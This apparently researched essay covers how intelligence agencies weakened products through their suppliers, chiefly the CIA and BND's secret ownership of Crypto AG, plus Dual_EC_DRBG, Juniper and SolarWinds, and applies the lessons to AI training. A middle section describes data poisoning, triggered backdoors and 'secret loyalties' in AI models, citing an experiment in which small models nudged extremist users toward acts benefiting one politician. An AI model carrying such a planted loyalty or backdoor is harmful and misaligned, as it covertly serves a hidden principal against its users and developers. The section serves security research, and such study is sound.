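# How Governments Have Weakened Technology Through Its Suppliers, and What Carries Over to AI Training

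## How a product can be weakened through its supplier

Weakening a technology through its supplier means changing a product before it reaches its users, so that whoever made the change can later read their messages, enter their networks or influence what the product does for them. The supplier, or vendor, is the company that makes or distributes the product, and the method works because customers cannot fully inspect what they buy. Security researchers call the result a backdoor, a hidden property that gives someone access or influence the users do not know about. Governments have put backdoors into cipher machines and network software. The companies that train large AI models are also suppliers, which raises the question of whether the same methods would work on them.

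### Why a state goes to the supplier

Without the supplier, an agency has to attack each target separately, which is slow. *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and colleagues, September 2013) reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which eavesdrops on foreign communications. One document described a British programme that by 2010 could unscramble the protected traffic of 30 targets, and whose staff hoped to add 300 more. A change made at the supplier reaches every customer at once, including those the agency has not yet thought of targeting. The customers also pay for the product and install it themselves.

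The NSA gave its reasons in *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a secret budget request for that year. SIGINT is signals intelligence, or eavesdropping. The agency asked for $254.9 million to influence, covertly or openly, the designs of commercial products made by American and foreign companies. It would then exploit those products knowing in advance what had changed, and it expected this to hold down the rising cost of finding a way into each system. "To the consumer and other adversaries," it wrote, the security of the systems "remains intact." This is the aim of exclusive access, which intelligence officials call NOBUS ("nobody but us"), meaning that only the party that planted a weakness should be able to use it. Exclusive access matters to a state whose own banks and ministries run the same products.

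In the 1990s the US government openly proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have guaranteed the NSA a key to encrypted communications. Conservative and liberal senators, companies and civil liberties groups objected, and the White House gave up the plan by 1996. Ball and colleagues date the start of the covert campaign to 2000.

### Keys, random numbers and finished programs

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The cipher algorithm is the method of scrambling, and many customers can share it. The key is a secret number that each customer feeds into the algorithm. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so one more bit doubles the work of guessing the key but adds almost no work for the user. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) say in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* that this imbalance is why attackers prefer to tamper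 with the cryptography rather than guess keys.

Lotus Notes, an office program of the 1990s, gives a clean example of what tampering buys. Its export edition used 64-bit keys, but with every message it also stored 24 of those bits in a form that only the NSA could unlock. An ordinary eavesdropper faced 2⁶⁴ possible keys. The NSA faced 2⁴⁰, about 17 million times fewer. (Lotus described the arrangement in its technical documentation, so it was not a secret in the strict sense, though plenty of customers may never have noticed.)

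A designer who wants to avoid such a visible concession can build an exploitable cipher, an encryption method that looks sound but that its designer can break with realistic effort. The owners of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, called such ciphers "readable". Or the designer can leave the cipher alone and weaken the random-number generator, the part of a system that produces the unpredictable numbers from which secret keys are made. Someone who can predict those numbers can work out the key, however strong the cipher is.

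A mistake in Debian, a free operating system, showed how much damage a weak random number generator can do. In 2006 a developer disabled two lines of code that a testing tool had flagged as suspicious, and almost certainly by accident removed most of the generator's randomness. Until May 2008, essentially every Debian system drew its keys from a pool of 32,767, few enough for an attacker to list them all in advance. The source code was public the whole time. Anyone who found the flaw could exploit it, which an intelligence agency wants to avoid. To keep others from exploiting a weakness, a designer can build it around a trapdoor value, a secret number that lets its holder reverse a calculation that nobody else can.

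Those two lines were in OpenSSL, a software library of ready-made code that many programs share. A flaw in a library, like a flaw in a supplier's part, can affect many products at once. When researchers disclosed another OpenSSL bug, Heartbleed, in 2014, somewhere between 24 and 55 percent of the million most popular websites ran a vulnerable version.

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A build system, the machines and programs that produce the finished software, then combines the source with libraries and translates it into a form made for computers. Most customers receive only this finished form. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, point out that this is true even of software whose source is public, so an attacker can alter a program during the build without leaving any trace in the source. They propose that independent parties build the same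 source and compare the results bit for bit. By 2021, more than 95 percent of Debian's roughly 30,000 packages could pass this comparison in tests. Customers of a closed commercial product have no source to build from, so they have to trust the supplier.

Customers usually do get a digital signature, which shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the file does. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) lists the signing of malicious code among the threats to the system. If someone tampers with a program before the supplier signs it, the supplier unknowingly signs the altered version, and the customer's check succeeds.

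### Three routes, four cases

A state can own the supplier and decide what it makes. The American CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, did this in 1970 when they secretly bought Crypto AG. The company sold to more than sixty countries, according to Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon*.

A state can instead shape the standard, the published specification that suppliers follow so that their products work together or qualify for government purchase. One example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that allowed for a trapdoor value. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US encryption standards, adopted it in 2006. Juniper, which sells firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network), built the generator into its products. In 2012, according to the password-manager company 1Password, an unknown party replaced the constant on which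 the trapdoor depends.

The third route is to tamper with the build. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software monitors other organisations' networks, and hid code in its updates. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received an altered update, a figure the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) repeats in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021).

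| Case | Route | Who made the change | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Ownership | CIA and BND | Purchase 1970; BND leaves 1994; CIA sells 2018; press exposure 2020 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Standard | NSA, on the evidence of leaked memos | US standard 2006; public warning 2007; leaks 2013 |
| Juniper | Takeover of the standard's weakness inside one product | Unknown | Change in 2012; in place for three years |
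| SolarWinds | Build system | Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service | Break-in from 2019; discovery late 2020 |

The SolarWinds intruders used the company's software update to get into its customers' networks, whereas the aim in the other cases was to read encrypted traffic. SolarWinds did not cooperate or know what was happening. Nobody has shown that Juniper agreed to the 2012 change either, but whoever made that change still wanted to read encrypted traffic. A behaviour planted in an AI model could serve either purpose, by leaking what users tell the model or by acting inside the systems where they use it.

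### How a large AI model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so many customers depend on a small number of suppliers.

Developers and contractors first gather huge amounts of text and other material, much of it from the public internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and put the rest into a standard form. In pre-training, the first stage of learning, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which are loosely comparable to the strengths of connections between brain cells. Developers regularly save a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint,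 so that they can go back to it or compare later versions against it.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably behave as its developers want. Post-training covers the later stages that shape its behaviour. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have it produce answers and reward the ones they want. This takes less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. During post-training, developers also run evaluations, which test what the model can and will do. They typically repeat the training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

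The developer next prepares the model for release by connecting it to filters, search tools and a chat window. It can then publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), or keep them on servers it controls and let customers send in requests (a closed-weight model). With a closed-weight model, the developer can change what every customer uses without sending them anything. Developers keep updating a model for as long as it is in service, often by further fine-tuning.

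Training resembles a software build, in that data and programs go in and a finished product comes out. But the developer of an ordinary program can read its source code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, stress that AI models learn their behaviour from data, so harmful training material leaves no equivalent of an altered line of code that a security tool could flag. The engineers who designed a cipher machine could see inside it even though its customers could not, but the supplier of an AI model has only a partial view of what is inside.

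### What someone could plant in a model

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds by the access each requires. Anyone can put text on the public internet and hope that it ends up in the pre-training data, but the attacker cannot tell whether it will get past the filters or have the desired effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it generally requires an insider, who may also know what the filters detect. They also worry about an attacker who replaces the finished weights with a tampered-with set.

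The planted behaviour can take three forms. Systematic bias is a slant that shows up everywhere, such as a model favouring one government's account of events. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying, since an evaluator can expose it by asking about the same subjects many times. Agreeing on what a neutral answer would be is harder. A triggered backdoor stays dormant until a particular input or situation, called the trigger, switches it on. The trigger might be a specific phrase, or signs that the model is working on government software. Ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor because testers have no reason to supply the right conditions.

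A secret loyalty is an undisclosed tendency, deliberately planted in a model, to advance one actor's interests. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call that actor the principal, such as a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. Researchers disagree about where the category starts. Banerjee and Aarne describe the sophisticated form, in which a model needs no trigger and schemes for its principal in all sorts of situations. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) treat secret loyalty as a matter of degree, with a backdoor that has a fixed trigger at one end, a broad loyalty at the other, and a narrow loyalty in between.

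The researchers also built a narrow planted loyalty into three small open-weight models. The models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views pointing that way. The behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1 percent when a different politician stood to benefit. A planted loyalty can therefore be quite selective, at least in small models under laboratory conditions. The experiment did not demonstrate the broad version, and nobody appears to have done so publicly.

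### Five questions for every route

A weakness in a cipher and a weakness in a model have little in common technically. They can still be compared by asking the same things about each:

- What access does it need? The Debian flaw took one person with permission to edit a file. Buying a company takes money, a willing seller and a way to hide the buyer.
- How many people must know? Each of them can talk, and some will change jobs or fall out with their employer.
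- Who can use it? A trapdoor value restricts a weakness to its holder, for as long as nobody steals or replaces it. A plain bug serves whoever finds it.
- How long does it last? This includes the time after discovery. Four months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, one survey found that 97 percent of the servers it scanned had not been properly repaired.
- What gives it away? It may be a mathematician's curiosity, a leaked memo, an odd log entry or a frightened employee.

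Schneier and colleagues graded known weaknesses on ten properties, and no case scored well for the saboteur on all of them. Dual_EC_DRBG scored high on control over who could exploit it but poorly on some aspects of secrecy, because getting it into a standard and into products took many people, and nobody could innocently explain having the trapdoor. The Debian flaw took only one person and had a believable innocent explanation, but it gave no control over who could exploit it. The grades are judgements and the sample is tiny, but the tension between control and secrecy seems real, because exclusive access has to be designed in, which involves other people and leaves evidence.

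All such comparisons are limited to operations that have been exposed, and agencies work hard to prevent exposure. The British eavesdropping agency GCHQ warned that it could lose its decryption capability at once if the mere fact of its success became known. Ball and colleagues found no names of participating companies in the documents they used, and The Intercept (2016) noted that all three news organisations behind the 2013 story had published those documents with redactions. Dobson and colleagues list four further German makers of encryption technology that the BND controlled, including AEG Telefunken and Rohde & Schwarz, but do not describe how the agency used that control.

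Even the exposed cases stayed hidden from most people for a long time. A parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, yet according to SecurityWeek the Swiss government learned of this only in late 2019. The four cases cannot show whether such secrets usually come out, because all four did. They also cannot show how often attempts succeed, because attempts that a company refused or an agency dropped are also missing from the record. They are much better evidence of how a route can work and of the specific ways it has failed.

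## Covert ownership: the purchase and running of Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments, and intelligence agencies secretly owned it for nearly half a century. Most of the public evidence comes from two leaked internal histories: a 96-page CIA account finished in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, draws on both. *Operation RUBICON* (Reuvers and Simons, 2020) also relies heavily on them. Reuvers and Simons run the Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, and advised the journalists on technical matters. The journalists' source let them publish only excerpts from the histories.

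The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) obtained the whole CIA history and ran its own inquiry. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) accepts the CIA document as authentic but finds its passages about Switzerland often vague and sometimes provably wrong, probably because the American authors knew little about the country. It assumes they wrote in good faith. They were also describing their own agency's success, which is a reason to treat their claims about results more cautiously than their account of who owned what.

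### An understanding without a contract

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine. An American factory built about 140,000 of them for the US Army. He later moved his business to Switzerland, where Crypto AG opened in 1952. His next model, the CX-52, alarmed American codebreakers, who could read most countries' messages largely because those countries used older Hagelin machines.

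William Friedman, an army cryptographer who became the NSA's chief cryptologist, had been Hagelin's friend since the 1930s. Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. Other countries would get weaker ones, and the United States would pay him up to $700,000 for the lost sales. According to Miller, the two men shook hands on this over dinner in Washington in 1951.

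Friedman's superiors were less keen. Reuvers and Simons report that an American committee turned the plan down, and then rejected a revised version in June 1951, because its members did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin still acted as if he had a deal, passing on details of his customers and, in 1952, sending Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to study. The Americans could also threaten to flood the market with surplus wartime machines.

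An understanding like this was cheap and involved very few people, but it was not binding. In 1957, as unsold stock piled up, Hagelin secretly sold 347 of the new machines to countries that were not supposed to have them.

### The licence, and a change of purpose

The CIA nearly bought the company in 1959 for about $2 million, but accountants then valued it at less and the NSA withdrew its support. In November 1960 the CIA settled for a written licensing agreement. Hagelin kept the company and could sell anything to NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland. A chart attached to the agreement governed sales to everyone else. Reuvers and Simons put his compensation at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, while Miller gives $855,000 plus $70,000.

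Up to this point the scheme had kept certain buyers from getting good machines, which intelligence officers call a denial operation. Denial is limited because a government that cannot buy a good machine from one company may buy one from another.

By the mid-1960s Crypto AG had to move from mechanical to electronic machines, but its engineers had almost no experience with electronics. Hagelin let the NSA design the cipher for his first electronic machine, the H-460, and the NSA made one that looked sound but that it could break. This changed the purpose of the scheme to "active measures," in which the company supplied weak machines and could supply them anywhere. Customers wanted the new machines because electronic ones seemed obviously better than mechanical ones.

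All this happened before the purchase. Hagelin's cooperation and his company's need for technical help made the sabotage possible. Ownership protected the arrangement in case Hagelin died or sold the company to somebody else.

### The purchase of 1970

By the late 1960s Hagelin was in his seventies, and that day seemed close. In January 1967 a French official offered to buy the company jointly with the Germans, and Hagelin reported the approach to the CIA. Two years later Wilhelm Göing of the West German cipher service flew to Washington to ask whether the Americans wanted to join the purchase. The NSA first declined, then changed its mind. The Americans insisted on leaving the French out.

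The BND could not cover its half of the price from its own budget, so it asked the engineering company Siemens to provide the money. Siemens backed out in December 1969, and the chancellor's intelligence coordinator raised the money instead. Hagelin sold the company on 4 June 1970, and on 12 June the BND passed half the shares to the CIA.

He received 25 million Swiss francs, which Reuvers and Simons convert to about $7 million. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million, which is closer to the francs' value at the time. Even adjusted for inflation, either figure is much less than the NSA later requested for a single year of influencing commercial products.

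### Hiding the owners

The agencies inherited much of the structure that hid their ownership from Hagelin. Around 1950, he had arranged for a Liechtenstein entity to own the company in order to reduce his taxes. On paper, that entity belonged to a second one, set up by the law firm Marxer and Goop. The real ownership lay in bearer shares, certificates that belong to whoever holds them, so no register named the owner. If anyone asked, the lawyers could reply that they did not discuss their clients. The structure looked like ordinary tax avoidance because it had started as that.

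The West German federal property office, which the BND often used for covert transactions, gave the purchase money to a Munich trustee firm, Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft. The firm bought the rights from Hagelin's foundation and handed the ownership papers to the property office, which passed them to the BND.

| Participant | What it did | Whom it took to be the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Marxer and Goop | Provided the owner on paper | The trustee firm |
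| Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft | Bought the company on behalf of others | The federal property office |
| Federal property office | Passed on the money and the papers | The BND |
| BND | Gave half the shares to the CIA | Itself and the CIA |

The trustee firm did not know that the CIA was involved. The lawyers may have guessed more than the table suggests, since their annual fee was mainly for "their silence and acceptance", according to the BND history quoted by Miller.

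Siemens had refused to become an owner but agreed to pose as one if anyone asked. It also supplied Crypto AG with an advisory board in return for 5 percent of sales, which made the story believable. The partners planned to tell French and Swedish intelligence that Siemens was the owner. If employees noticed that the company was taking instructions from outside, the story would give them a respectable explanation, whereas silence would leave them looking for one.

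### Running the company

The two agencies set policy at regular meetings that were in effect secret board meetings. At first, the chief executive, Sture Nyberg, was the only member of the official board who knew about the CIA. Later chief executives also knew. Heinz Wagner, who came from Siemens, had technical training at the NSA before he took over in 1976. Hagelin kept the sale from his own son Bo, who had handled the company's American business and died in a car crash in November 1970.

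Nearly all the other employees, more than 250 by the mid-1970s, were working for the CIA and the BND without knowing it. Instructions reached them as technical advice. The German cipher service worked through the Siemens advisers. The NSA worked through Intercom Associates, a CIA front that posed as a consultancy, and through Motorola, which developed electronics for Crypto AG. (Motorola's chief executive knew that American intelligence was supplying the designs, but the agencies led him to believe that Siemens owned the company.)

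Engineers in the research department kept noticing and repairing the weaknesses, so the partners needed someone there who knew the secret and could bear to keep it. One research head, who also came from Siemens, started drinking under the strain and eventually lost his job after a traffic accident.

In 1979 the agencies found Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, who came to a Munich hotel for what he thought were job interviews. During the lunch break, two intelligence officers told him who owned the company, and he immediately agreed to take part. As scientific adviser, he met American and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought their designs back to the company's engineers, few of whom felt able to argue with him. The CIA's historian called him the "irreplaceable man", and the operation's dependence on one person was a weakness.

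The owners also intervened in the market. Crypto AG ran smear campaigns against competitors and bribed officials; one executive took ten Rolex watches to Riyadh. Around 1987 the CIA ordered Wagner to abandon a joint venture with the Australian company RanData because Australian intelligence did not control the firm. Sales grew from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the agencies split the profits. According to the German history, BND officers delivered the CIA's share in cash in an underground car park.

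### Quarrels over allies

The partners had originally agreed that NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines. The NSA kept taking countries off that list, including Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey and eventually Belgium. The BND objected to spying on its own allies, and one of its officials complained that for the Americans "in the world of intelligence there were no friends". Some of these countries were also Germany's close partners in Europe, which made the prospect of exposure much worse for Germany.

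The two owners controlled what went into Crypto AG's machines, but they were not alone in knowing the secret or in having access to the customers' messages. The Americans had briefed the British without telling the Germans, which caused a serious row in 1973. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged details of Crypto AG's weakened ciphers in an alliance called Maximator, which *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) dates to 1976. According to the CIA's own history, as many as five or six countries may have been reading the messages.

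### Hans Bühler and the German exit

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, during a business trip to Tehran. He did not know who owned the company or that it sold weakened machines. Miller presents the arrest as Iran acting on an old suspicion. In 1986 President Reagan had publicly described the contents of secret Libyan messages, and the Iranians knew that Libya used Crypto AG equipment. Reuvers and Simons report that the accusations against Bühler did not mention rigged machines, and that the CIA later concluded Iran wanted someone to trade for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. Iran resumed buying from Crypto AG almost immediately, which fits the second explanation better.

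Iran demanded $1 million for Bühler's release. The BND paid the full amount after the White House stopped the CIA from contributing half. Bühler came home in January 1993, traumatised and full of questions. Crypto AG fired him two months later, which dismayed both agencies because they would have preferred to keep him close. He contacted Peter Frutiger, a research head the company had dismissed in 1977. In March 1994, Bühler correctly said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company.

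By then the Germans were already leaving. Profits had dried up, and they feared the reaction in Europe if the story came out. The head of the BND raised the matter with the CIA's director in May 1993, the partners signed a memorandum that December, and the CIA took over the remaining shares on 30 June 1994 for about $17 million.

The CIA maintains that it went on sharing the intelligence, as it had promised, but a BND officer recalls that the Americans altered some of the ciphers and that the Germans would have been blind without help from Sweden. Widman, who retired in January 1995, also had doubts about the new arrangement, because he thought having two owners had kept each of them honest.

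### Twenty-five years of suspicion

In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the most damaging evidence so far. Minutes it had obtained from a 1975 meeting at Motorola listed an NSA cryptographer, Nora Mackebee, as a representative of Intercom Associates. Michael Grupe, Crypto AG's chief executive, knew the truth but blamed disgruntled employees and called the rest "pure invention". He had already denied the allegations on Swiss television, and the CIA's historian thought that appearance might have saved the programme. A later chief executive, Armin Huber, claimed that ownership through a Liechtenstein holding company made outside involvement impossible.

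At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia. The operation nevertheless lasted until 2018.

One reason is that nobody could prove the case, although GPDel describes two attempts by the Swiss federal police. In 1977 Frutiger told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The army's signals office obtained a suitable machine only in 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the description in the manual. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any manipulation, and the rest had heard rumours. The police could trace the owners only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German money in it. In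 1997 they sent the company, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive investigation.

Suspicious customers also had few safe alternatives. Egypt complained for years and then bought from the Austrian company Mils Electronic. Reuvers and Simons say that company was also under Western control, though they are unsure to what extent. Other customers accepted a replacement cipher or a plausible excuse from Widman. Many governments, especially poorer ones, never got round to replacing their machines. The Soviet Union and China had distrusted Crypto AG from early on and never became customers. Rumours about the company mainly protected states that could do without its machines.

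### The end of the company

Changes in the market hurt Crypto AG more than newspaper coverage did. Encryption was moving from special machines into ordinary software, and even poor countries could afford it. By the mid-1990s the company would have gone out of business without American government money.

In 2018 the owners broke up the company. Its managers took over the Swiss business as CyOne, which sells only to the Swiss government. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the brand and the international business, and he says he knew nothing about the CIA's involvement. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story in February 2020. Swiss officials had already suspended the successor companies' general export licences. By July Linde's firm was preparing to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

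### What Swiss intelligence knew

GPDel questioned 32 current and former federal officials. Its best evidence was a set of files that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had kept in a converted army bunker. They showed that from autumn 1993 the service had reliable information about who owned Crypto AG and knew that the company exported weak machines. The service did not try to stop the exports. It collected customer lists and technical details so that it could also read messages encrypted on the machines, and later it did so with American consent. The committee judged the cooperation lawful but concluded that it made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did.

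Inside the service, only the head and one or two others knew at any time. They did not tell the army command or the ministers above them. When the federal police investigated, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. It also kept the secret from GPDel, which held sessions on cryptology in 2007 and 2009. In 2017 the director of the successor agency refused even to accept a written note on the matter. The service first told a defence minister, Viola Amherd, in August 2019.

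Reuvers and Simons write that the Swiss government had known since at least 1993. The committee's finding is narrower because it separates the intelligence service from the ministers. It could not determine whether one minister, Kaspar Villiger, had been told who the real owners were. According to the CIA history, a member of Crypto AG's board told Villiger, who was defence minister in the early 1990s, but the board member denied ever having known and Villiger could not remember any such conversation.

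Switzerland's own Crypto AG machines appear to have been secure, and every check that GPDel learned of supported this. Hagelin had insisted on it from the beginning, but the Swiss also checked for themselves. Their specialists could test the equipment and sometimes influence its design, and they knew what to look for from what the intelligence service had learned about the weak ciphers. They found flaws in several types of device and fixed them themselves. GPDel stresses that checking a cipher takes the same skills as breaking one.

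It also recommends buying only from suppliers that make their equipment in Switzerland and can prove they are Swiss-owned. This safeguard is less convincing, because Crypto AG made its machines in Switzerland and the federal police could not find out who owned it.

### Omnisec, Philips and Gretag

Another Swiss manufacturer, which SRF identified in November 2020 as Omnisec, did sell insecure devices to the federal government. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* recounts that Omnisec's customers included the bank UBS and the Swiss intelligence services, which were exploiting Crypto AG's weak machines at the time. Reuvers and Simons list Omnisec among the companies that Western intelligence owned. Miller reports only that the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption firm and propped up a third, and that the documents give no details.

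Intelligence agencies could get most suppliers to cooperate without buying them. According to BND sources, intelligence officers visited new encryption companies and offered help with ciphers and export licences in return for machines whose messages they could read. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, cooperated in the 1980s when Turkey wanted to use the Aroflex, a secure NATO machine, for its diplomatic messages as well. Philips, the NSA and Dutch intelligence produced a special version that looked like the original but contained a weaker cipher.

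Edgar Gretener, the founder of another Swiss company, Gretag, refused to cooperate with the Americans. After he died in 1958, the new owner, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy, turned down repeated American approaches because the business was profitable. Crypto AG cut its prices to keep customers from switching to Gretag and spread damaging stories about Gretag's machines. Gretag's profits fell in the early 1990s, and Ciba-Geigy sold it to the American telephone company AT&T, which bought it at the CIA's urging. The Americans wanted the part of Gretag that made encryption equipment for transfers between banks, but Gretag had sold that part to Omnisec just beforehand, without AT&T's knowledge.

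## How Crypto AG's machines were weakened, and who noticed

The crudest way to rig a cipher machine is to make it hide the key inside every message it sends. The journalist Wayne Madsen wrote in 1998 that Crypto AG's machines did this. Reuvers and Simons know of only one that did, the CSE-280 voice encryptor, which hid its key in the signal at the start of each transmission. The other rigged machines had weakened ciphers that still took computing power to break, though according to Miller the rigging sometimes cut months of work to seconds. The agencies also had to intercept the messages.

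The only flaw in such a machine was its cipher, which was weaker than it looked. A suspicious customer who opened the machine would find no extra component or strange signal, and would need a codebreaker's skills to notice the weakness.

### Wheels, bars and manuals

Crypto AG's text machines produced a key stream, a long series of numbers that the machine combined with the message one character at a time. The receiver's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and removed it. If the stream is truly random and never reused, no amount of computing will break the message. One version of the CX-52 read a random stream from punched tape, and Hagelin meant to sell it only to friendly countries. In 1960 he sold a large batch to Brazil, which the Americans had secretly listed as a target. He then talked the Brazilians into swapping the machines for an exploitable model.

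The ordinary CX-52 made its stream with six metal wheels of different sizes. If wheels with 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 positions each moved one step per letter, they would all return to their starting positions only after about 2.8 billion letters. The best version moved its wheels irregularly, by zero to five steps, and defeated the existing methods for solving Hagelin machines. But some settings made the stream repeat after a short time, and a careless user could easily choose one.

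Repetition is dangerous because two pieces of text are encrypted with the same stretch of key stream. A codebreaker can cancel out the stream by subtracting one encrypted piece from the other. This leaves a mixture of two pieces of ordinary language, which is much easier to untangle.

In 1965 Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the NSA, designed a modification that always gave a long cycle. Crypto AG advertised the result, the CX-52M, as the more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers. But the NSA could predict the cycle, and Hagelin knew this and kept quiet. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* describes the new version as weaker than the old one.

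The strength of a machine also depended on the metal bars that drove its wheels. One set moved the wheels irregularly, another moved them all by the same number of steps, and a third made the machine work like Hagelin's older, weaker models. Hagelin gave these variants secret designations that did not appear on the labels.

The agencies could also weaken a machine's security through its manual, without changing the machine itself. In 1963 the NSA and the CIA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that customers would get different advice on secure use. That same year the French military police received a batch of CX-52s with a manual that, according to Crypto Museum, gives more advice on proper use than other customers got. This is consistent with the plan, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately left the advice out of the other manuals.

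### How a shift register makes a key stream

Electronic machines replaced the wheels with shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells that each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1. At each step, every bit moves one place along, and the bit at the end leaves the register as output. The circuit fills the empty cell at the other end with the sum, modulo 2, of the bits in chosen cells. This sum is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd.

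A register with four cells is enough to show the principle. (This is a teaching example and not Crypto AG's cipher.) Let each new bit be the sum of the bits three and four places back:

*s*ₙ = *s*ₙ₋₃ + *s*ₙ₋₄ (modulo 2)

Start with 1000. The fifth bit is the sum of the second and the first, 0 + 1 = 1. The sixth is the sum of the third and the second, 0 + 0 = 0. Carrying on in this way gives

100010011010111

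after which 1000 comes round again and the whole series repeats. Fifteen bits is the longest possible cycle for four cells. They can hold sixteen different patterns, but one of these is 0000, which would produce nothing but zeros for ever.

The series looks quite random if you only count patterns. It has eight ones and seven zeros, and when it is written in a circle, every four-bit pattern except 0000 appears exactly once.

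To encrypt a message, the machine adds the key stream to it bit by bit, again modulo 2. The message 01100101 and the stream 10001001 give 11101100. The receiver adds the same stream again to get the message back. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses the message can add it to the encrypted version to get the stream. Codebreakers call this a known-plaintext attack, plaintext being the message before encryption. Official messages often begin and end with standard phrases, so an eavesdropper could plausibly guess part of one.

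Now suppose the eavesdropper has recovered eight bits of the stream, 10001001, and knows that the register has four cells but not which of them it adds. Each new bit must be the sum of some of the four bits before it.

- The fifth bit is 1, and the four before it are 1000. The rule must therefore include the bit four places back, since that is the only 1 available.
- The sixth bit is 0, and the four before it are 0001. The rule leaves out the bit one place back.
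- The seventh bit is 0, and the four before it are 0010. The rule leaves out the bit two places back.
- The eighth bit is 1, and the four before it are 0100. The rule includes the bit three places back.

The eavesdropper now has the whole rule and can calculate every later bit. Making the register longer does not help much. A 100-cell register with well-chosen sums produces about 10³⁰ bits before it repeats, but 200 consecutive bits are enough to work out the rule. Designers therefore combine several registers or add steps more complicated than a simple sum. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether such a combination is secure, which gives a dishonest designer plenty of opportunity to hide a weakness.

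### The H-460

Jenks saw this opportunity. Miller quotes him as saying that an electronic circuit, if "carefully designed by a clever crypto-mathematician", could seem to produce endless random characters while repeating itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Reuvers and Simons describe the weakness less specifically, as a stream that looked random but was exploitable. The exact method is still not public. Crypto Museum appeals for a detailed description of the cipher in *H-460*, its page about the first machine built on Jenks's idea.

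Users of the H-460 entered a basic key of 25 letters. That allows about 2 × 10³⁵ different keys, far more than anyone could try one by one. But a large number of keys doesn't protect against someone who knows a faster way to break the cipher, so customers who judged the machine by its key length could wrongly think it was safe.

The NSA delivered the first version of the cipher in March 1965, and Crypto AG then took years to build a machine around it. Miller dates the launch to 1967, while Crypto Museum dates it to 1970. The Italian army ordered 280 machines and sent back the first 82 because changes in temperature and vibration made them fail. Siemens helped redesign the machine, which went back on sale in 1972.

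In November of that year the NSA refused to tell the German cipher service how to break the weakened machine, even though the Germans half-owned the company selling it. The NSA argued that the design was older than the joint purchase. The following spring it agreed to explain the method, on condition that nobody wrote anything down.

### From the NSA to the HC-500 series

Crypto AG's engineers began work on a successor in 1970 and still had no finished machine in 1973. The NSA thought it could design one in six months, which proved too optimistic. In mid-1974 the owners brought in Motorola.

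The NSA wrote the algorithm, and the CIA's front company, Intercom Associates, passed it to Motorola's government electronics division in Phoenix. Engineers there programmed it into Motorola's new 6800 microprocessor. Crypto AG built the finished design into its own machine, the HC-570. Motorola delivered prototypes in September 1975, and the first 30 machines went on sale in early 1977. Siemens developed a portable model, the HC-520, which also used an NSA algorithm.

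According to Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-570*, this was probably the first time anyone had put a cipher algorithm into software in this way. Software made it easy to produce two versions of the same machine. Approved countries were supposed to get the secure version, and nearly everyone else got the readable one. A buyer could not tell them apart by looking at the case or using the keyboard.

### Engineers who kept finding the flaws

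Engineers who did not know about the sabotage took the weaknesses for mistakes, and some were good at correcting them.

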